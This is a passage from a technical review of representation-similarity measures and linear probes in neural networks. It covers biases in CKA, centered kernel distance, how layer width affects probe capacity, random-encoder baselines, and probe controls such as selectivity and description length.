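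Ordinary CKA was high in all conditions. For fMRI, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was about zero for both controls and for the MEG data, and small but positive for fMRI. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern from earlier studies, in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later layers.

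Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA also responds to general structure in brain data, such as a typical fMRI response to images. The chance formula provides a simpler explanation. Shuffling a recording preserves its effective dimension and therefore its chance level. Random numbers have a higher effective dimension than real responses, so they score higher. Giving each random voxel the mean and standard deviation of a real one did not change the results for random data because the voxels remained independent of each other.

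Region size alone could produce a misleading result. On average, the primary visual cortex (V1) had 997 voxels and the left fusiform face area had 112. If both contained only independent noise of equal variance, then on 720 images any network layer would score about twice as high with V1 as with the face area.

### When the units are a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs, but not for missing neurons. Electrodes in brain recordings reach only a small fraction of a region's neurons, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that this makes debiased CKA too low.

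This error also comes from self-comparisons, this time of units. The numerator sums squared covariances between units of different systems, so it never pairs a unit with itself. Each factor in the denominator compares a system with itself, so it pairs every unit with itself as well as with the others. When few units are sampled, these self-pairs make up a large share of the total, which makes the denominator too large and the score too low.

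If the two recordings contain d₁ and d₂ units, all with the same variance, and the full populations have effective dimensions D₁ and D₂, then

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/d₁) × (1 + (D₂ − 1)/d₂))

For two identical populations, whose true CKA is 1, the formula gives:

| Units recorded from each population | Effective dimension 20 | Effective dimension 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
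| 200 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Using more inputs does not help. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues averages only over pairs of different units in the denominator, and leaves out each input's comparison with itself.

They tested the corrected score on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each, spread over the visual areas V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). They split the electrodes of one area in one animal into two groups, whose true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the corrected score stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. The corrected score between the two animals was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

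The correction changed two conclusions. First, relative to the similarity between animals, the networks matched all three areas about equally well. Their best-matching layers resembled V1 more closely than IT, which alone could suggest that networks are worse models of IT, but the similarity between the animals fell by a similar factor. Second, Chun and colleagues compared one area's representations of different object categories, where a low score means that the area represents the categories differently. Debiased CKA suggested that V1 already does this, but the corrected score was near 1, as one would expect of an area that responds mostly to simple visual features.

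They also dispute Murphy and colleagues' conclusion from the random matrices that debiasing makes CKA independent of the number of units. This holds only when the true value is zero, because the error multiplies the true value. If voxels count as a sample, the fMRI scores of large and small regions are still not directly comparable. For a population with effective dimension 300, the formula multiplies the score by 0.88 with 997 voxels and by 0.52 with 112. For a given region, this factor is the same for every network layer, so it does not affect which layer the region matches best.

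### Samples and whole layers

The true value of CKA can depend on whether a network's units count as a sample. The two 768-wide layers of independent noise discussed earlier have a CKA of about 0.43 on 1,024 inputs. If the units are the whole layer and the inputs are a sample, 0.43 is too high, because the score falls towards a true value of 0 with more inputs. If the inputs are fixed and the units are a sample, 0.43 is too low, because the score rises towards a true value of 1 with more units. Two infinitely wide layers of noise would both place all 1,024 inputs equally far apart, so the distances between inputs would follow the same pattern in both layers.

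It is usually right to treat the units of a trained network layer as the whole representation rather than a sample from a larger population. A layer of width 768 has no other units, and the next layer receives only these 768 activations. For example, a layer might have 25 units, each a random mixture of the 100 equally strong directions of a reference layer. Its debiased CKA with the reference is about 0.45, and correcting for the sampling of its 25 units raises this to about 1. The corrected score is right for 25 electrodes in a large population that represents all 100 directions, but wrong for a network layer, which has lost 75 of them.

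The unit correction also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer so that its coordinates become its principal directions leaves all distances and the uncorrected CKA score unchanged. But after the rotation, different coordinates are uncorrelated, so the corrected denominator is zero and the corrected score is undefined. The correction therefore makes sense only when the researcher has sampled individual units.

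This can happen in artificial networks too. A researcher may store only a random subset of a layer's channels to save memory, or treat a randomly initialized network as a finite draw from an infinitely wide one. It makes sense to correct only the brain's side of a brain-network comparison if all of the network's units are available.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Correcting each part of CKA does not make the whole unbiased, because the score divides by a square root of estimated quantities. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator can be unbiased for all populations. In their counterexample, all units of the first population respond to the inputs in the same way. In the second, a share p of the units respond like this and the rest respond in an unrelated way. The true value is then

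CKA = p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

A recording from the second population contains a random number of units of the first kind. The probability of drawing any given number of these units is a polynomial in p, so the average result of any formula applied to the recording is also a polynomial in p. The true value is not a polynomial in p, so no formula's average result can match it throughout any range of p.

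Chun and colleagues found that the division causes much less bias than sampling units does, and that averaging the parts over repeated samples before dividing reduces the division's bias further.

Xiong and colleagues instead avoid the division. They divide each layer's Gram matrix by its width, centre it, and take the mean squared difference between the two matrices over all pairs of inputs. This is the squared centered kernel distance, which is 0 for identical representations. It uses the same terms as CKA but only adds and subtracts them, so unbiased estimates of the terms give an unbiased estimate of the distance.

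They prove that the variance of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it can take four times as many inputs and units. The error falls faster when the two representations are nearly identical. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so it is the same for natural images as for simple patterns. Balanced samples need fewer measurements to reach a given bound. For example, the bound is about the same for 100 inputs with 100 units per system as for 10,000 inputs with 67 units. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in trained image classifiers and in monkey recordings, and recommend using about as many inputs as units.

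The distance cannot replace CKA because it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all of a layer's activations puts it at a considerable distance from the original. Standardizing every coordinate to variance 1 does not make the distance a suitable replacement either, because two unrelated layers with the same effective dimension D then have a squared distance of 2/D, which is 0.2 for D = 10 and 0.002 for D = 1,000. Unrelated high-dimensional layers therefore look close together, and a small distance has no fixed meaning across layers with different spectra.

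### Dominant directions and shifted points

Even with unlimited inputs and all units, CKA can depend on very little of a layer. Ding and colleagues' deletions in BERT, which removed almost all principal directions before CKA noticed, are one example. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive another from a simple construction. They copy a layer, leave a share p of the inputs where they are, with p at most one half, and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As this distance grows, CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

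p/(1 − p) × (squared length of the unmoved inputs' mean) / (mean squared length of all inputs) × √D

where D is the effective dimension of the original layer and all lengths start from the centre of the data. In the end, the copy varies almost entirely along one direction, which separates moved from unmoved inputs. The limit measures how much of the original layer's variation follows the same division.

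One test of this used two sets of 10,000 points, each drawn from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The centres of the cubes were 1.1 apart, so a simple rule could separate the sets. Moving one cube away in a random direction left all distances within each cube unchanged, but CKA with the original arrangement quickly dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the shift grows. CKA reaches 0.2 at a shift of about 11, which is less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube.

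Davari and colleagues took a small CIFAR-10 classifier's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 training images and moved those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and modified representations fell to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier classified over 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used for. CKA compares distances, and the shift changes many of them. But if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, the shift doesn't affect the network's output. CKA is therefore a poor guide to whether two layers serve the same function in the network.

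#### A single outlier

Moving one input far enough has the same effect. If the input originally has typical length, CKA between the layer and its altered copy approaches √D/(n − 1) as the input moves farther away, where D is the layer's effective dimension and n is the number of inputs. This limit is 0.001 for 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100. It equals the chance level against a layer with an effective dimension of 1, so one displaced input can make a layer look unrelated to its own copy.

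The distance has to be large; in the same example, CKA falls to about 0.7 when the input moves 30 times the typical length, and to about 0.1 at 100 times. The start-of-sequence vectors of some language models are outliers of this kind. CKA is close to 1 if both layers have the outlier and close to 0 if only one does, regardless of the other inputs. Debiasing removes the outlier's comparison with itself, but its comparisons with all other inputs also grow as it moves away, so an outlier that is far enough away still dominates the score.

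Leaving out special tokens avoids this case. Another option is to limit extreme values. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compare language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of captions and images. Before computing debiased CKA, they clip all activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values and scale every vector to length 1. But clipping can affect conclusions. Shi and colleagues found that one trend across language models reversed when they scaled the vectors without clipping them. Studies should therefore report such steps and check the results without them.

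#### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues also retrained a CIFAR-10 network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced tables in which the scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network with the raised scores, training had moved part of one class far from the others, much as in their construction. They also made ResNets that were two to five times the normal width show the score pattern of a narrow ResNet, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

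These networks show that models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different CKA patterns, but they were trained with CKA as a target, so they do not show that ordinary training produces misleading scores. High scores can also mislead. Early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network had fairly high CKA with each other, but very different filters.

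### Kernels and bandwidth

CKA can use other measures of similarity than the inner product. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces K_ij by

exp(−(distance between i and j)² / (2σ²))

The kernel's bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar. Williams shows that CKA with this kernel is equivalent to comparing transformed distances, which at first grow with the original distances and then level off. With a small σ, CKA therefore ignores differences between large distances.

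Distances grow with width, so a fixed σ would treat wide and narrow layers differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* sets σ to a fraction of each layer's median distance, which also makes the score independent of scale. With a suitable fraction, the results were close to those of linear CKA in most experiments.

This adjustment does not make the chance level independent of width. The chance formula holds for any kernel, with the effective dimension taken from the centred kernel matrix. For two unrelated layers with independent normal coordinates of equal variance and 1,024 inputs, it gives approximately:

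| Kernel | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| RBF, σ = median distance | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| RBF, σ = 0.5 × median | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 × median | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the distances are so concentrated that every input is similar only to itself. Both kernel matrices are then almost diagonal, and any two layers score 1. This probably explains an apparent exception in the test with two cubes, where RBF CKA fell as sharply as linear CKA when σ was the median distance or half of it, but did not change when σ was 0.2 times the median. Davari and colleagues warn that such a small bandwidth may capture only trivial relationships. Debiasing removes the diagonal, but when all other entries are close to zero, very little signal is left to compare.

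A kernel that levels off could still help if two layers order the distances between inputs the same way but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that such stretching alone can bring linear CKA close to zero without changing any input's nearest neighbours. In practice, the stretching seems to matter little, at least between vision and language models. For 136 pairs of models, they predicted one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy in the median pair, so a different bandwidth is unlikely to reveal much more agreement between these models.

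## Why a wider representation gives a probe more capacity

A linear probe is a regression from a layer to a set of labels, so it shares the main weakness of regression scores. If the layer has enough coordinates, the probe can fit any labels on its training inputs. The extra coordinates don't always improve its accuracy on new inputs, and can lower it when there are few labels and little regularization.

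The probe computes a score for each class by multiplying every coordinate by a weight and adding up the products and a constant. It then picks the class with the highest score. With ten classes, the probe has 7,690 adjustable numbers at width 768 and 40,970 at width 4,096. With two classes, it needs only one score because the sign can decide the class, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers at width d.

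### Cover's counting theorem

There are 16 ways to divide four points in a plane between two classes. If no three of the points lie on a line, a straight line can separate the classes in 14 of these, however the points are arranged. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put opposite corners in the same class. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the two exceptions put it in a different class from the other three.

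Cover's theorem extends this count to any width. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of the line, contains more than d of them. If the probe has m adjustable numbers, then

separable labellings of n points = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the four points, m is 3 and the sum is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, give the formula for hyperplanes through the origin, where m equals the width. The probe's constant term adds one.

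Cover (1964) proves the theorem in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane separates the existing points into two classes, the new point can always join at least one of them. It can join either class only if some separating hyperplane passes through it, and this condition leaves one fewer adjustable number. The number of separable labelings for n + 1 points and m adjustable numbers is therefore the count for n points and m numbers plus the count for n points and m − 1 numbers.

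Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of all labellings that the probe can fit. This share equals the probability of fewer than m heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 inputs in general position with random binary labels:

| Width | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 256 | about 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| 450 | 0.1% |
| 499 | 50% |
| 512 | 79% |
| 550 | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 100% |

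The share of random labelings that a linear probe can fit perfectly rises from almost none to almost all as the width grows by about a hundred coordinates. Cover puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random labels per weight, where this share passes one half. Perfect training accuracy on 1,000 inputs would therefore be strong evidence of structure at width 256 but no evidence at width 1,024.

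### Correlated coordinates and penalties

Real activations are often not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the number of separable labellings is then no greater than for a layer whose width equals the number of independent directions in the data. If the activations of a 4,096-wide layer span only 300 directions, a probe can fit about 600 random labels, the same number as for a layer of width 300.

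Effective dimension does not set this limit. In the earlier example where one direction holds 90% of the variance, the effective dimension is 1.23, but the layer still has 4,096 independent directions. A probe can use the weak ones if its weights are large enough, so an unrestricted probe resembles CCA in this respect.

A ridge penalty changes this because it makes large weights costly. For a regression probe with penalty α, the effective number of weights is

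λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + α)

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions. Take two layers of width 768 whose strongest direction has variance 1, and set α to 0.0001. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as 1/i, the probe has about 740 effective weights. If it falls as 1/i², it has about 144. A penalty that hardly restricts the probe on one layer can thus restrict it severely on another of the same width.

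### Accuracy on new inputs

When a probe has memorized random labels, its accuracy on new inputs is at chance, which is 50% for two balanced classes, at every width. Width affects test accuracy when the labels relate to the activations, because training has to identify the useful directions among the others.

Suppose two equally common classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, and all other directions contain independent noise of equal variance. The best possible accuracy is then 84%. A regression probe reaches approximately the following accuracy on new inputs:

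| Width | Training labels | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 | 83% | 83% |
| 768 | 1,000 | 64% | 77% |
| 64 | 10,000 | 84% | 84% |
| 768 | 10,000 | 82% | 83% |

With 1,000 labels and no penalty, the probe scores 19 points lower on the wide layer than on the narrow one, although both layers contain the same information. Adding a penalty closes most of the gap, and using 10,000 labels closes nearly all of it. If every coordinate instead separated the classes by half a standard deviation, the probe would score higher on the wide layer even with 1,000 labels and no penalty, at more than 99.9% compared with 97% on the narrow layer.

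Cover also calculates how often a new input is ambiguous, meaning that two hyperplanes fit all the training labels but disagree about it. If the labelling is chosen at random from the separable ones, almost every new input is ambiguous until there are two labels per weight. Above that, with β labels per weight, the share of ambiguous inputs in a wide layer is about 1/(β − 1), which is still 11% at ten labels per weight. Real classes tend to form clusters, which makes prediction easier. Cover's calculation leaves this out, so real probes need fewer labels than it implies.

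### Sentence encoders of different sizes

Sentence-embedding researchers noticed the effect of width early because they routinely used the same linear classifier to compare embeddings of very different lengths. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, tested encoders with 300 to 4,096 coordinates on six tasks, such as recognizing sentiment or question type. They also trained word vectors of increasing length on Wikipedia and averaged them over each sentence.

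The accuracy of these averaged word vectors rose with length, but by less and less. Eger and colleagues also report this pattern from three earlier papers. At equal length, the Universal Sentence Encoder (512 coordinates) and Sent2Vec (700) had little or no advantage over the averages, so much of their apparent lead over the usual 300-coordinate average came with the extra length.

This does not show that the classifier's capacity caused the rise, because longer word vectors come from separate training runs and may also contain more information about the words. The comparison was unfair under either explanation. The rise is also gradual, unlike Cover's sharp threshold, which applies to fitting random labels and not to accuracy on new sentences.

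Eger and colleagues recommend comparing embeddings of equal length and reporting results for a small neural network as well as a linear classifier. They cite an experiment in which switching to such a network raised accuracy by 3.4 points for one encoder but only 2.2 for another, InferSent. The choice of probe can therefore affect which encoder looks better.

### Encoders with random weights

A more direct test widens an embedding without training anything. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random weights to build sentence embeddings of width 4,096 from ordinary 300-dimensional word vectors. Their simplest encoder multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and then combines the results over the sentence. Another passes the words in order through a random recurrent network. They compared both with InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought,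 which took about a month to train.

The first column of scores below is the average over ten tasks, two of which use correlations instead of accuracy. The other two columns come from probes for specific properties:

| Encoder | Width | Ten tasks | Which of 1,000 words occurs | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 79.9 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8 | 97.1 | 49.8 |
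| Random recurrent network | 4,096 | 82.7 | 92.4 | 62.9 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 57.3 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 69.4 |

InferSent scores 4.7 points above the short averaged word vectors, but only 1.8 points above the random recurrent network. A researcher who compared InferSent only with the averaged vectors would credit training with more than twice the gain. SkipThought scores slightly below the random network, although its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage.

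The word probe has one set of weights for each of 1,000 words, so widening the embedding from 300 to 4,096 coordinates raises the number of weights from 300,000 to about 4.1 million. The random projection beats both trained encoders on this task. It stays at chance on detecting swapped words because it discards word order, which extra width cannot restore.

To give a linear probe more capacity, the extra coordinates also can't be linear combinations of the existing ones. If the encoder multiplied the word vectors by a random matrix and averaged them, the resulting sentence vectors would still span at most 300 dimensions, and a linear probe could do no more with them than with the original averages. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the words in the sentence avoids this limit because the maximum is nonlinear.

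When Wieting and Kiela built random encoders with 24,576 coordinates, accuracy rose on most tasks. In classifying question types, the random recurrent network improved from 87.9% to 92.2%, above InferSent's 90.8%. But when they used a random projection, which adds no new directions, to expand the finished InferSent and SkipThought embeddings to the same length, the averages over the ten tasks fell by 1.1 and 1.7 points respectively.

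More width did not help on every task. Wieting and Kiela tested widths from 512 to 24,576 coordinates and saw signs of overfitting on two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. They advise researchers to compare a trained encoder with a random one of the same width.

### The random-features argument

There is a general reason why random encoders do so well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, set it out as follows:

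1. Suppose a property of the input, such as an object's position, equals a weighted average of infinitely many random features. A random feature could be a unit with random incoming weights.
2. Draw d of these features at random, give each the weight it has in the infinite average, and divide the sum by d.
3. The result is an average of d independent terms that is correct in expectation. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R measures how large the weights have to be.

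R is small for simple properties and large for complicated ones. With K = 1, keeping the expected squared error to at most 0.01 takes 100 random features if R = 1 and 10,000 if R = 10. With enough width, a linear probe can therefore read almost any smooth property from an untrained network. The argument guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training the probe still requires enough labels to find them.

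In a simulation with two hidden variables, an untrained network of width 100 already allowed an almost perfect linear readout. Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on artificial scenes with four people and two animals. The probes predicted the 12 coordinates of their positions, with 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. The values are R² on the test images, with the ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation:

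| Encoder | Width | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The advantage of pretraining shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17 within the DINOv3 family and disappears for ResNet-50. This is expected if a wider representation gives a probe more capacity, but these networks also differ in ways other than width. Three other untrained transformers of width 768 scored between 0.45 and 0.58, well below the untrained DINOv3-B, so architecture matters about as much as a doubling of width. A probe on the raw pixels of the shrunken images, which have 3,072 coordinates, scored 0.995, higher than any encoder.

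The probe's penalty also affects the scores. With the same fixed penalty for both encoders, the pretrained DINOv3-B scored 0.88 and the random one 0.33, instead of 0.91 and 0.66. The random features had 14 to 29 times less total variance in this family of tests, so the fixed penalty restricted their probe much more. More than half of the apparent gap between the two encoders came from using the same fixed penalty.

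At practical widths, training still improves probe scores, especially for properties that are hard to compute from the pixels. Under the fixed penalty, the random DINOv3-B reached an R² of 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the smaller animals, while the pretrained model reached 0.89 and 0.87.

### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to distinguish a layer organized mainly around the probed properties from one that merely contains them somewhere:

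- **Reverse predictivity** is the share of the layer's variance that a linear regression can predict from the properties, instead of the other way round.
- **Spectral concentration** takes as many of the strongest principal directions as there are independent properties, scales them to equal variance, and measures how much of their variance the properties predict.
- **Out-of-distribution transfer** measures how well a probe works under changed conditions, such as scenes with the same layout drawn in another style.

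| Test | DINOv3-B, pretrained | DINOv3-B, random | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-50, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reverse predictivity, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Transfer to the other style, correlation | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

For DINOv3-B, all three tests distinguish the pretrained encoder from the random one more clearly than the probe does. For ResNet-50, the pretrained network does better on reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, but the random one transfers better.

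Reverse predictivity avoids the capacity problem because its predictors are the 12 properties, and their number doesn't change with width. However, the score can still fall as width grows. Suppose each property occupies one direction, and all other directions have the same variance but are unrelated to the properties. A probe could read the properties perfectly at any width, but reverse predictivity would be 12/96 = 0.125 at width 96 and 12/768 = 0.016 at width 768. In the DINOv3 family, it fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.17 for the largest, while ordinary probe performance rose.

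Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also divide reverse predictivity by its ceiling, the share of variance in the strongest directions. Even with this correction, reverse predictivity is not a general measure of quality. On simple pictures of single shapes, the random DINOv3-B scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09, and dividing by the ceilings widened the gap to 0.74 against 0.11. The random encoder had an effective dimension of only 1.9, and most of its variance followed the few properties that determine such pictures. These tests help to interpret a probe's accuracy, but they cannot replace a comparison with a random encoder.

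### When the wide layer's advantage is real

The extra capacity a probe gets from a wider layer is sometimes a real advantage of that layer rather than a distortion to correct. Like a linear probe, the next layer of the network begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, and each of its units receives all d coordinates. If a property is easier for a probe to read linearly from a wide layer, it is also easier for the next layer to read. Someone who plans to train a linear classifier on a model's full activations, for instance to detect harmful requests, also needs to know how well the whole layer works. In these cases, reducing the wide layer to the width of a narrow one would remove part of what the comparison should measure.

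The argument fits the last layer of a language model best, because a linear map turns its activations directly into scores for the next token. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theoretical results about linear concepts often cover only this layer, although researchers use them to justify probes in the middle of a network. Later layers can also combine a middle layer's activations nonlinearly, so a linear probe on that layer may understate the information they can use.

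*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) treats every probe as an estimate of the total information that a layer contains about the labels. A probe with more capacity usually estimates this quantity better but does not change it. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layers before it, so when linear probe scores peak in the middle of a network, the information there is easier to read but has not increased. Linear probes for spoken words showed such a peak in a 24-layer speech model. Using the layers after the probed one as a trainable probe gave higher estimates and a less pronounced peak.

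If a probe is meant to measure the total information in a layer, a narrow layer's low score can be an underestimate, which a stronger probe would correct. But total information doesn't show what a network has learned, since the raw input contains at least as much of it as any layer. An untrained wide layer can also have a real advantage in linear readability, so that advantage doesn't have to come from training. Claims about learning therefore need a comparison with random encoders or with control tasks that use random labels, but claims only about what a linear probe can extract do not.

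Even for a claim about linear reading, the number of labels has to match the intended use. A network adjusts its next layer over its entire training run, while a probe may have only 1,000 labels. In the earlier example with one useful direction, a probe trained on 1,000 labels without a penalty reaches 64% accuracy at width 768, although the right weights would reach 84%. The 64% score understates what the rest of the network could read from the wide layer, but it is accurate for someone who has only 1,000 labels and trains a probe the same way.

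## Controls for probes on layers of different width

A probe has more weights on a wide layer than on a narrow one, so a higher score on the wide layer does not necessarily mean that the network has learned more. Researchers control for this by measuring how much a probe can memorize, limiting its complexity, or repeating the test on an untrained network. None of these controls completely removes the effect of width, and the best known, selectivity, can make a wide layer look worse than it is.

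### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built tasks that a probe can solve only by memorizing. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control version, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "river" was assigned the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence.

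In the second task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as an object depends on its verb. In the control version, each vocabulary word is randomly assigned one of three rules: always choose the word itself, always choose the first word of the sentence, or always choose the last.

The same words recur in new sentences, so a probe that has memorized the random rules also does well on test data. The score is

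selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo, an early language model whose layers are 1,024 wide:

| Probe | Tags: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependencies) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
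| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises part-of-speech tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control task accuracy by over 20 points, so the small gain in tagging may reflect the probe's capacity rather than information in ELMo. Hidden layers add 3 to 5 points on dependencies, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that the simplest probe misses some information about sentence structure.

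#### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Suppose two layers are 256 and 768 wide, and each gives 1,000 vocabulary words one fixed vector per word. In both, the words form two classes that lie ten standard deviations apart along one direction, and all other directions contain independent noise. For the control task, each word draws one of two labels at random. A regression probe without a penalty then scores approximately:

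| Width | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 72% | 28 |
| 768 | 100% | 97% | 3 |

Both layers separate the real classes equally well. The wide layer has lower selectivity only because its probe has more weights to memorize the random labels with. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its task.

Selectivity can also differ between layers of equal width. A linear probe for tags reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word embeddings. A difference in selectivity between layers of different width can therefore come from the width or from how easily a probe can identify individual words.

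In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks more generally. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, since memorized words are a large part of knowing a language.

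#### Random labels for each input

Later studies often randomize the labels differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without tying the labels to recurring words. If each input is labeled independently and the probe is tested on new inputs, memorizing the training labels doesn't help. Control accuracy is then at chance at every width, so selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant.

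As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Such a control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't correct for width.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses shuffling for a narrower purpose, to control for position in a model's reasoning. Its probes predict success from hidden states at different positions, and success rates differ between positions. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can learn only each position's success rate. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. In Qwen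 2.5 7B, the average margin was 0.263. Position therefore does not fully explain the real probes' performance. The control does not adjust for the models' different widths, which are 4,096 for LLaMA and 3,584 for Qwen.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) compares four Pythia models with widths from 512 to 2,048. Its probes for memorized text scored 5.1 to 8.2 standard deviations above each model's own results on shuffled labels. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the scores in any of the four models, but the comparison doesn't show how much of each score depends on width.

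Some studies omit control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, argues that control tasks do not apply to its design because no word appears in both the training and the test data. This split prevents the probe from looking up memorized words. The study also argues that its probe, a single linear layer, has the lowest possible capacity. That is true only for a given width, because a linear probe can fit more labels on a wider layer.

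Testing probes on new inputs already catches much of the memorization. Many of the 1,272 probes in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted their training data, but 72% of these had the right answer among their top ten predictions for fewer than 10% of test inputs. The paper credits the control task with exposing such cases, but the low test scores are enough to show them.

### Description length

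Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code works as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. The sender and the receiver each train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on all labels sent so far.
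3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels. Each block is about as large as everything sent before it, so the amount sent roughly doubles every time.

If the first block has t₁ labels, then

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum runs over all later labels. The code is short if the probe makes good predictions after seeing only a few labels. For ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers, Voita and Titov found:

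| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

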